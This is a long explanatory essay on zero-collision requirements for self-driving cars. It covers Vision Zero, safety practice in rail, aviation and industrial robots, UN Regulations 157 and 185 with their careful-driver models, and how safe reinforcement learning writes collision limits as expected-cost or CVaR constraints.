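# Zero-collision requirements in autonomous driving and the soft constraints used to pursue them

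## Why some fields demand zero collisions

Under a zero-collision requirement, a self-driving car must never cause a crash, though the exact wording varies between regulators and companies. The requirement applies to the automated driving system, the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is active. Most research on training such systems instead aims to make crashes rare on average.

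In much current research on automated driving, a policy chooses what the car does next. A policy is a rule, often a trained neural network, that picks the next action based on the current state, which is the positions, speeds and other facts about the car and its surroundings at one moment. Researchers often produce the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for driving well. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

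Reward alone is a poor guide to safety. As Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a self-driving car may earn a high reward by going fast while raising its chance of hitting something. Researchers therefore assign a cost, separate from the reward, whenever a safety condition fails. Each moment at which the condition fails is a violation. In a simulator, a violation may be a collision, but it may also be leaving the road or coming too close to another vehicle.

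The cost can be limited by a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint must hold at every step of every drive. With a soft constraint, the policy may break the rule for a penalty, or need satisfy it only on average or with some set probability. Zhao and colleagues treat collision avoidance as a hard constraint, because whether a car is hitting something depends on the state at that moment and not on the rest of the drive. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) likewise defines a safe system as one that never enters an unsafe state. Yet most of the early work that Zhao and colleagues survey limits either the total cost of a drive or the probability of breaking the rule.

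Even a small limit on expected cost can allow many collisions. Suppose each collision is assigned a cost of 1 and the limit is an expected cost of 0.001 per drive. A fleet that makes 100,000 drives a day can then average 100 collisions a day and still satisfy the constraint.

### Three meanings of "zero"

If a lorry runs into the back of an automated car waiting at a red light, the car has failed a requirement to have no collisions of any kind, but it has probably met a requirement to have no preventable ones. From here on, "preventable" means that a specified reference driver would have avoided the collision in the same situation. A driver stopped at a red light can do very little about a lorry coming from behind.

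Suppose a researcher runs a policy through 1,000 simulated drives, with the constraint that the car stay at least two metres from every other vehicle, and records no breach. This is zero violations of a mathematical constraint in a test. The result is useful but very different from the other two, because the constraint leaves out pedestrians and the drives may leave out fog. A car that passes another at 1.9 metres also violates the constraint without touching anything.

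People can easily slip from one of these meanings to another, usually a more impressive one. No driving system can achieve literally zero collisions on its own, because other vehicles can hit even a parked car.

### Reasons for demanding zero

Perhaps the most natural reason to demand zero collisions is that death is irreversible. Zhao and colleagues give a small-scale example in which a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, because letting go anywhere else is an irreversible failure of the task. Limits on an average suit quantities that can build up and even out, such as fuel use or tyre wear, but they are poorly suited to failures like this. The argument from irreversibility applies to serious injury rather than to all contact, because many collisions cause only repairable damage. Even for serious injury, it does not by itself justify a limit of zero.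 People accept small chances of irreversible harm whenever they have surgery or climb a ladder, and few of them think this is a mistake.

People who have surgery or climb ladders agree to the risk, but a pedestrian on a crossing has not agreed to any risk from the software in an approaching car. Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian transport researcher, argued in 2005 that road deaths are less special than this suggests, because people drive voluntarily, just as they ski or swim, and nobody calls for skiing without deaths. The comparison is weak because most people travel by road for lack of a practical alternative, and much dangerous driving puts someone else at risk. Consent therefore still matters, but its absence alone cannot require zero risk. Every car on a public street, whoever or whatever drives it, imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it, so such a requirement would rule out road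 traffic altogether. The lack of consent does support a much stricter limit on the risk to people outside the car than on the risk to its passengers.

Another argument is that good driving elsewhere does not make up for an injury. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, an early statement of the Swedish road-safety policy of that name, list among its ethical rules that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Richard Allsop, a British transport researcher, objected in 2005 that "living is much more than just keeping safe". Societies do exchange some safety for speed whenever they set a speed limit above walking pace.

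The rule against exchange, though, has a precise and fairly modest application in the design of a driving policy. Keeping cost separate from reward already prevents one kind of exchange, because no amount of fast, comfortable driving can then offset a cost above the limit. But a limit on average cost still allows one person's injury to be offset by thousands of other people's uneventful journeys. Anyone who takes the rule seriously should object to this as much as to mixing cost with reward, and only a constraint on each drive removes the averaging.

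The remaining reason for demanding zero is that any positive target looks like permission. Supporters of Vision Zero hold that aiming for any number of road deaths above zero means consenting to that number. But people seem able to work towards a positive number without treating it as permission. Sweden, where Vision Zero began, set an interim target of 220 road deaths for 2020 and counted 223 in 2019, without anybody concluding that 220 deaths were acceptable.

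The worry that a target above zero works as a permission is better founded in machine learning than in politics. If leaving a smaller gap earns more reward, maximising reward under a cost budget favours smaller gaps until the expected cost reaches the budget. A road authority that is below its target can be satisfied with that result, whereas an optimisation procedure uses the remaining budget wherever doing so increases reward.

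Some also argue that demanding zero does harm. A goal that nobody can reach may lead people to give up. Research on goal-setting partly supports this, since harder goals tend to increase effort up to a point and produce resignation beyond it, but nobody has shown that road-safety work under Vision Zero has reached that point. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has raised a more awkward problem, which is that people have reason to stop reporting accidents when their organisation measures and rewards success by the absence of accidents. Similarly, a developer of automated cars could reach zero violations by narrowing what counts as one.

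### Vision Zero

Vision Zero is the best-known attempt to make zero a goal of public policy. The Swedish parliament adopted it in October 1997, and many other countries and cities have since done the same. Its founding claim, as Tingvall and Haworth state it, is that death or serious injury in the road system "can never be ethically acceptable". The policy moves final responsibility for safety from road users to the people who design roads, vehicles and rules. Users must still follow the rules, but if they don't and somebody gets hurt, the designers must take further steps.

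Vision Zero does not demand zero collisions. *This is Vision Zero*, the Swedish Transport Administration's own summary, identifies the main problem as whether accidents lead to death or lifelong injury, not whether they happen. Tingvall and Haworth go further, accepting that a safe intersection might have more accidents than a less safe one. Roundabouts are the standard example. They tend to produce more crashes than traffic lights, but at lower speeds and with far fewer deaths. A training objective that penalized every collision equally would rank the roundabout as the worse design.

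The method derives maximum speeds from what a human body can survive. Tingvall and Haworth assume that cars are well designed and everybody wears a seat belt, and they give long-term maximum speeds of 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h at intersections where cars can hit each other from the side, 70 km/h where cars can collide head-on, and 100 km/h or more where neither side nor head-on impacts are possible. This makes mobility "a function of safety", in their phrase, so a town that wants traffic to move faster than 30 km/h must first separate it from pedestrians.

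The obvious objection to demanding zero collisions is that it is unaffordable or, taken literally, would bring traffic to a halt. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, found that the most common criticism of the policy was that it is irrational. The Norwegian economist Rune Elvik made the strongest version of this criticism in 1999, arguing that because money is limited, a society that spends without restraint on one cause of death has less for the others, and total mortality could rise. His inference from spending to deaths is weak, because it relies on a correlation between income and long life and treats the cost of a regulation as income lost to everybody. But the narrower objection that the same money might save more lives elsewhere doesn't depend on that inference and remains valid.

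Supporters answer that nobody proposed reaching zero at once, and Tingvall and Haworth say explicitly that zero is not a target for a certain date. On this view, people still compromise between safety and cost, but they treat each compromise as a temporary concession for later improvements to remove, whereas under cost-benefit analysis it would be considered optimal and left in place. Rosencrantz and colleagues add that a goal need only be approachable, just as political movements have fought for freedom and equality for centuries without expecting to achieve them fully.

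This seems a good defence of a national policy, but it applies poorly to a car. A parliament can treat zero as a long-term goal and accept compromises in the meantime, but a driving policy has to pick an action several times a second, and each action either satisfies the constraint or breaks it. Whoever writes the constraint must therefore decide in advance what the car does when no perfectly safe action is available.

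### Railways, aviation and industrial robots

Trafikverket supports its case by arguing that rail, shipping and air transport take it for granted that accidents should cause no deaths. Those industries do profess this principle, but their practice is more varied.

Railways pursue zero collisions by reserving track for each train. In *A beginner's guide to signalling with semaphores* (2020), the signaller Mick Nicholson explains that the traditional British method divides the line into block sections and, in normal working, allows only one train in each. Two trains that are never in the same section cannot collide, even if a driver misjudges a distance. According to Network Rail's *Signals explained* (2018), the system can permit a movement only when the movement is known to be safe, so signals tend to turn red when a train's position is lost or a component is faulty. Passengers know the resulting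 delays as "signal failure".

Railway signalling comes about as close to a hard constraint as any transport system does, but it still fails occasionally because people build and maintain it. The Office of Rail and Road's *Strategy for regulation of health and safety risks* (2017) recounts the collision at Clapham Junction in London in December 1988. An overworked technician had left a redundant wire where it could touch a relay, and a signal showed green even when there was a train on the track beyond it. One train ran into the back of another, and 35 people died. The regulator also lists programming errors, at six places since 2005, that let trains enter occupied sections. None of these errors led to a collision, but they were violations in the terms used here, and the railway treats them as warnings that an accident like Clapham could happen again.

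Railways also limit what they will spend to reach zero collisions. After Clapham and another fatal crash, the British industry and government considered fitting the whole network with automatic train protection, which would have braked any train whose driver passed a red signal. They rejected it as unaffordable. A cheaper system, fitted at key locations, removed an estimated 85 per cent of the main-line risk from trains passing red signals. In 2017 the Office of Rail and Road reported that no passenger or worker had since been killed or injured on the main line from that cause. This excellent record came from trading safety against cost, which the strictest reading of Vision Zero forbids.

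An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait as a train can, so aviation relies on distance. Under the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, the American rules for air traffic controllers, aircraft near an airport must typically stay 3 miles apart when they are within 40 miles of the radar antenna and 5 miles apart beyond that. At cruising altitudes in much of the world, aircraft that are not separated horizontally must be 1,000 feet apart vertically.

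Controllers and pilots sometimes break these distances, and aviation authorities estimate the resulting risk of collision. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) describes the method for the 1,000-foot rule. A collision requires two aircraft to overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at once, so analysts estimate the chance of each overlap and combine them. For example, an aircraft that passes others six times an hour, taking a minute each time, spends a tenth of its time in lengthwise overlap. The analysts add the risk from human error to the risk from faulty altimeters and similar equipment. They work out the human-error risk from reports of aircraft at the wrong height, using the number of minutes each spent there and the number of flight levels it crossed. The total should not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in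 200 million hours.

Aviation's declared goal is zero, but the industry also has an official ceiling for tolerable collision risk, which the risk in some airspace sometimes exceeds. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, quotes the council president of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, on "the goal of zero fatalities", and gives the agency's count of 296 deaths on scheduled commercial flights in 2024. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), from its airspace safety group for Asia and the Pacific, puts the 2025 collision risk in the region around Australia at 2.2 × 10⁻⁹, well below the ceiling. On the routes between North America and Hawaii, the risk was 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, above the ceiling but down from 15.1 × 10⁻⁹ the year before. Most of the height errors on those routes came from one control centre giving the next the wrong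 details when handing over an aircraft. The routes stayed open, and the remedy was better handovers and software that warns controllers of conflicts.

Aircraft separation rules set a seemingly hard minimum distance to meet a soft constraint, a limit on the expected rate of collisions. This works partly because the margin is so large. Aircraft that lose this separation are still very unlikely to collide, so authorities can count the near misses and learn from them. A car in city traffic routinely passes other road users at a metre or two and has no comparable buffer.

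Industrial robots are the closest comparison to cars, because they work among people who move as they please. Two standards, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 for robots that share a workspace with people, give designers two main ways to deal with contact. One is to stop the robot before contact happens. Sensors measure the gap between person and robot, and the robot must stop if the gap falls below a protective distance. That distance is the sum of how far the person could walk and how far the robot could travel while the robot reacts and brakes, plus an allowance for sensor error. The guarantee depends on the assumed walking speed, so it may fail if somebody lunges at the arm. The other way is to allow contact but limit its force and pressure to what the affected part of the body can tolerate.

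A robot can be designed for zero collisions by having it stop before contact, or for zero injuries by limiting the force of contact. The force limits are based on what the human body can tolerate, as are Vision Zero's speed limits. A light robot arm can move slowly enough to stay within them and still do useful work. For a car weighing well over a tonne, the nearest equivalent is the maximum of 30 km/h that Tingvall and Haworth allow wherever a pedestrian might step out. On any faster road that pedestrians can reach, safety depends on avoiding contact altogether.

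## Deciding which collisions the requirement forbids

No car can prevent every collision on its own, so a regulator who requires zero collisions must decide which ones the car is responsible for avoiding. Regulators have tied this responsibility to what a good human driver could have avoided. That makes the standard possible to meet, but someone has to specify how a good driver drives.

### UN Regulation 157

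UN Regulation 157, the first international rule for an automated driving system, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), lets the system drive at up to 130 km/h and change lanes.

The central requirement is that the active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". "Cause" excludes collisions such as a lorry hitting a stationary car from behind. "Foreseeable" excludes freak events, although the regulation does not define the word. "Preventable" matters most, and an annex links it to the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver.

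The next sentence of the regulation is stricter. It requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely and without causing another one, and it doesn't mention a human driver. The annex also accepts that the system may be able to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards. Together, these passages suggest that a car that can react faster than a person must do so. But the annex gives a method only for working out what the human could have done, so the human standard is much easier to check.

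The duty looks stable. In May 2026 the UK proposed amendments to the same paragraph that would clarify the duty and keep the ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The UK also wants manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle, and the authority would then have 14 days to upload the information to a database for other countries.

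Beyond the general duty, the regulation lists situations in which the system must avoid a collision outright. It must stop behind a stationary vehicle. It must not hit a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in closer than the minimum following distance, which is 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. When driving at up to 60 km/h, it must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it need only have strategies for making such a collision less likely. The regulation states that the system might not always avoid a collision in other conditions, but it must not switch itself off when they arise.

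A formula covers the cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the difference in their speeds, *v*. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, the time to collision is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

A car braking at 6 m/s² closes a distance of *v*²/(2 × 6) while it loses a speed difference of *v*. Dividing that distance by *v* gives a time of *v*/(2 × 6) seconds, and the other 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before braking. The duty applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

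### The reference drivers

For situations that the formula does not settle, the annex offers two computer models of a competent and careful driver as guidance. They cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and cut-outs, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. Both models can brake but cannot steer to avoid a collision. An engineer simulates the situation using one of the models as the driver. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated car is expected to avoid it too.

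| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the reaction to a cut-in | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The cars' paths are due to cross and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | About 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |
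| Further condition | Time to collision below 2 s | None |

Model 1 represents a driver who does nothing until an emergency and then brakes hard. Model 2, also known as the fuzzy safety model, represents a driver who anticipates. It first compares how long the other car needs to close the sideways gap with how long the automated car needs to get completely past. If the other car will close the gap first, the model checks the gap ahead.

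That check produces two scores between 0 and 1. The precautionary score is 0 if the automated car could stop comfortably even if the other car braked fully, and 1 if it could not stop in time even by braking as hard as it can. In between, the score rises steadily as the gap shrinks. The emergency score works the same way but assumes the other car keeps its present speed. If the emergency score is 0, the model brakes at the precautionary score times 4 m/s². Once the emergency score is above 0, braking increases from 4 towards 6 m/s².

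Suppose an automated car is doing 108 km/h (30 m/s) on a motorway with lanes 3.5 metres wide. A car in the next lane is 24 metres ahead, doing 72 km/h (20 m/s). Both cars are 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and each is in the middle of its lane. The slower car starts to drift towards the automated car's lane at 1 m/s without changing its forward speed, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second.

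The other car's wheel reaches 0.3 metres past the marking after 1.15 seconds, when the gap is 12.5 metres and the time to collision is 1.25 seconds. Under the formula, the automated car must avoid this collision because that time is above the threshold of 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds.

Model 1 hits the back of the other car at roughly 12 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable. The drift passes 0.375 metres after 0.375 seconds, and the two delays add 1.15 seconds, so braking starts at 1.525 seconds with 8.75 metres left. Because the braking force takes 0.6 seconds to build up, matching the other car's speed would take about 9.5 metres.

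Under Model 2, the same collision is preventable. The other car takes 1.7 seconds to close the sideways gap and the automated car takes more than 3 seconds to get past, so the model starts to react as soon as the drift begins. It brakes after 0.75 seconds, with 16.5 metres left, and even comfortable braking at 4 m/s² takes only about 14 metres.

In this example the formula determines the answer, because it is a requirement and the models are only guidance. But if the other car swerved across at 2 m/s, its movement would be visible for less than 0.72 seconds before the wheel reached the reference point, so the formula would no longer apply. The answer could then depend on which model the engineer chose.

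### Tests of the reference drivers

A model of a careful driver should at least avoid the collisions that ordinary drivers avoid. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked this with 38 real near-crashes. They came from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. In each, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time.

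The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars from video and corrected them with radar data where available. They then deleted the volunteer's braking from the record, let the car continue at a constant speed, and put each model in control from the moment it commanded braking. The other car always followed its original path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash, so only those 24 could be used to test whether a model could prevent one.

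Model 1 crashed in three of the 38 events. It reacted in 34 of them, and in 27 of those it braked later than the volunteer had, with a median delay of half a second across all 34. All three crashes happened when the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model's delays are the same however fast the other car swerves, whereas people seem to react sooner in more urgent situations.

Model 2 never crashed, but it may be too cautious. It braked before the volunteer did in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five of them. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

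Three crashes are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Using near-crashes gives the humans a limited advantage over the models: humans avoided a collision in every near-crash by definition, but only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Leaving out cases in which distraction had contributed also favours the humans, but two-thirds of the drivers were under 35 and none were chosen for their skill. Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 cannot be considered competent and careful in near-crashes. This seems right, because under model 1 the duty would excuse an automated car for collisions that ordinary drivers avoided.

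Model 2 has the opposite error. If it brakes at a slight wobble that a careful person would ignore, it is already out of danger when the other car swerves. The collision then counts as preventable, although perhaps no human would have prevented it. This is unfair to the manufacturer but much less worrying for everyone else on the road.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which developed the fuzzy model, had judged it more favourably. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared it with the two models then in Regulation 157 and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an industry proposal for calculating safe distances. Those three models assume that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. The fuzzy model also accounts for anticipation, which greatly reduced the number of situations classed as unpreventable. On real traffic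 data, it was the most suitable of the four for separating preventable from unpreventable situations. It was then added to the regulation as model 2.

The developers were evaluating their own model, and their data came from everyday motorway driving, which contains few emergencies. Olleja and colleagues point out that even in this data, the model often reacted to cars that never left their lane. In both studies, anticipation greatly changes which collisions count as preventable, but neither establishes how much anticipation to expect from a careful driver.

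### UN Regulation 185 and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two regulations that cover automated driving in general. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which authorities approve each type of vehicle. Global Technical Regulation 26 is its counterpart under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the main requirements: manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

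Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent out a treaty notice on 30 July that gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. Even then, national authorities will still have to issue approvals before driverless cars can use public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Global Technical Regulation depends on each country writing some or all of it into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

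Regulation 157 already defined "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk, for the people in the car and other road users, that is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This test is separate from the test of whether a collision was preventable, because a car could cause a preventable collision and still pose less risk overall than a careful driver if it avoided enough of the collisions that careful drivers have.

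The new texts focus less on particular manoeuvres than Regulation 157 does. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls it the draft's "center of gravity".

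For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car will not hit any pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided. It might argue that its tests cover every kind of crossing on the streets where the car will operate, and present results from simulation, test tracks and public roads as evidence. The authority examines all this and can ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft still required the system to avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects". In May 2026, experts were still discussing how far the system's duties extend to animals. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting, according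 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a system might meet on the road, in as much detail as the behaviour of cyclists.

The definition of a careful driver has also become less definite. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the careful driver is a general concept for comparison and manufacturers explain how they apply it. They may use a reference-driver model, a standard of good behaviour or several methods together, and no method is presumed better than the others. This flexibility is sensible for city streets, where two braking models could never cover every situation. But two manufacturers could then define preventable collisions differently and both win approval, if each persuades an authority.

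The rules still need work. In September 2026 the UK listed mismatches in Regulation 185, where a requirement has no corresponding assessment or an assessment has no corresponding requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The drafting group is due to discuss the assessment of the careful driver at its next meeting, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Final proposals for amending both texts are due by January 2029.

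After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars in service and report on their performance. Collisions are rare, so monitoring may also have to use near misses and other warning signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the same American driving study that supplied the 38 cut-ins. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures could help reveal a fault before it injures many people, but neither is accurate enough to replace injury counts.

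### National and European rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a careful and competent driver as its standard. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as such drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

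British law already used almost the same phrase for human drivers, but the two standards are less similar than their wording. A motorist commits the offence of careless driving when their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. That test applies to a particular piece of driving, so a good record is no defence. The 2024 Act uses the careful driver to set a level of safety for vehicles as a group.

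The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require evidence that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" (EUR-Lex). As adopted in 2022, they also gave an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Manufacturers could use another measure if they showed that it also ruled out unreasonable risk. The Commission most recently amended the rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

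A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drove five hours a day would cover about 180 million hours a year, so it could be involved in about 18 deaths a year and still meet the 2022 figure. The figure is therefore a soft constraint, and it makes explicit the remaining risk that a promise to avoid all preventable collisions can obscure.

Germany has gone further than most countries in specifying what a car should do when it cannot avoid a collision. In 2017 the transport ministry's ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, cars should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and designers should try to keep dangerous dilemmas from arising. If harm is unavoidable, the car must put human life before animals and property. It may not choose between people by age, sex or health, and it may not offset one victim against another, although programming that reduces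 the total number of injuries may be justifiable.

These last two provisions conflict. The commission tried to reconcile them by distinguishing a general policy of reducing injuries, which lowers everybody's risk in advance, from a decision to sacrifice a particular person. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of the code binding. The car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not give either more weight because of personal characteristics.

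So even in Germany, the ban covers only collisions that the car could have avoided, and separate rules apply when a collision is unavoidable. A driving policy needs both parts, because a ban alone gives it no basis for choosing between hitting a barrier and hitting a cyclist.

The United States is considering testing automated vehicles on particular skills. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, described a plan to identify these "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends, and Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies.

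The plan came after Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the country, had recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway service because its vehicles drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A competency test could catch faults like these before anyone gets hurt, which a rule about collisions cannot do. But a car can pass every published test and still crash in a situation the tests don't cover. The plan has not yet produced any binding requirement. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover behavioural competencies and safety cases, among other topics. It is taking comments until July 2027.

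### Better than the average driver

Many people would settle for a simpler standard, under which an automated car may go on sale once it causes less harm than the average human driver. They argue that people die in ordinary crashes while a safer car waits for approval. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research institute RAND, modelled the choice in 2017 and found that, in most of their scenarios, allowing cars onto the road when they were only 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Their result depends on assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve, but the basic argument is hard to dismiss.

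The average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, who cause a large share of serious crashes. A car could beat that average and still be clearly worse than a sober person who is paying attention. This is the main argument for comparing the car with a careful driver instead.

An average also allows harm to shift from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars replacing them would kill 20 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, so the automated cars would be better than average, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%.

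The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on this before their joint report of 2022. They offered three standards: safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low. Others were concerned about how fairly the risk would be distributed, or wanted a measurable standard. The average-driver standard is the easiest to measure because national crash statistics describe average drivers, and there are none for careful drivers alone.

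Philip Koopman, an American safety engineer, and the law professor William Widen object to any reliance on averages. In 2023 they argued that the law should give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible when the computer driver breaches it. If a motorist drives past a stopped school bus and hits a child, a court would not consider how many other children the motorist has safely passed. Koopman and Widen see no reason to let a company plead its fleet's good record. An average standard would let a manufacturer leave a known fault alone if its fleet was far safer than human drivers overall, while their proposal would give it a reason to fix the fault.

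A duty of care does not require zero collisions, because a driver who took reasonable care and still hit somebody has not breached it. It is also little help in deciding when to release a car, since courts apply it to one crash at a time, after the event. It would be odd to keep a car off the road because it sometimes makes a mistake no human would make, if it avoids a hundred deaths for each one it causes, though a better average is no adequate answer to the family of the person it killed. It is sensible to use overall risk to decide whether a car may operate, and to apply a duty of care in each case to decide who is responsible for a crash and what the manufacturer must fix.

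Regulation 157 already comes close to this by limiting overall risk and separately banning preventable collisions. The weak point is the reference driver, because applying a duty in each case requires somebody to say what a careful driver would have done, and the regulation's own two models give different results for an ordinary cut-in at 24 metres.

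## Writing the requirement as a mathematical constraint

To train or test a driving policy against a phrase such as "preventable collision", an engineer first has to turn the phrase into a function that a computer can evaluate at every moment of a drive. The engineer then has to decide how often, if ever, the policy may break the resulting limit.

The usual starting point is a safety function, h(s). It takes the state s and returns a number that is positive when the car is breaking the safety condition and zero or negative otherwise. If the rule is to stay at least two metres from every other vehicle, the function could be

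h(s) = 2 − (distance in metres to the nearest vehicle)

At five metres h is −3, and at 1.9 metres it is 0.1. The cost is then

c(s) = max(h(s), 0)

The cost c(s) of a state s is zero while the car obeys the rule and rises with the size of the violation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines cost this way, though many simulators assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step. The total cost of a drive with *n* steps is C = c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(sₙ).

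Researchers have proposed several ways to limit this drawback. Four of them, ordered roughly from loosest to strictest, cover most of the field.

### A budget for the average drive

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

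E[C] ≤ d

Here E[C] is the average total cost over all the drives the policy might produce, weighted by their likelihood, and d is the cost budget. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on automated driving, still presents this as the usual model for safe reinforcement learning.

Suppose each collision counts as 1 against the budget and a typical drive is 10 km long. A budget of 0.01 then allows one collision per 100 drives, or one per 1,000 km. For a car to average a million kilometres between collisions, the budget would have to be 0.00001.

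That calculation gives every collision the same weight whenever it happens. Many training algorithms instead discount later costs, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step that passes. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision one minute into the drive counts for only 0.0024, so a policy that crashed at that moment on every drive would satisfy the budget of 0.01.

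Budgets in research can be far looser than this. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested simulated robots on standard tasks with a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step counts as 1, a robot can be unsafe in 2.5 per cent of its steps and stay within the budget.

Limiting the average also leaves individual drives almost unconstrained. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small problem. At each step a machine can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If average damage may not exceed 5, the paper's policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. About a sixth of runs then do no damage, and about a third do more than five units. If the limit of 5 applies to every run, the best policy goes left exactly five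 times and then stops, which requires keeping track of the damage already done.

A limit on collisions is much stricter when it must hold on every drive than when it must hold only on average. If each collision counts as 1, a limit of 0.01 on every drive forbids all collisions, because even one would exceed it.

### A limit on the worst drives

A designer who worries about the bad drives can limit their average cost directly. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst share α of drives. The constraint is

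CVaR(C) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du ≤ d, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of drives do not exceed. With α = 0.1, this means that the worst tenth of drives must have an average cost of at most d.

In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, 90 out of 100 drives have a cost of 0 and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but the average over the worst tenth of drives is 100.

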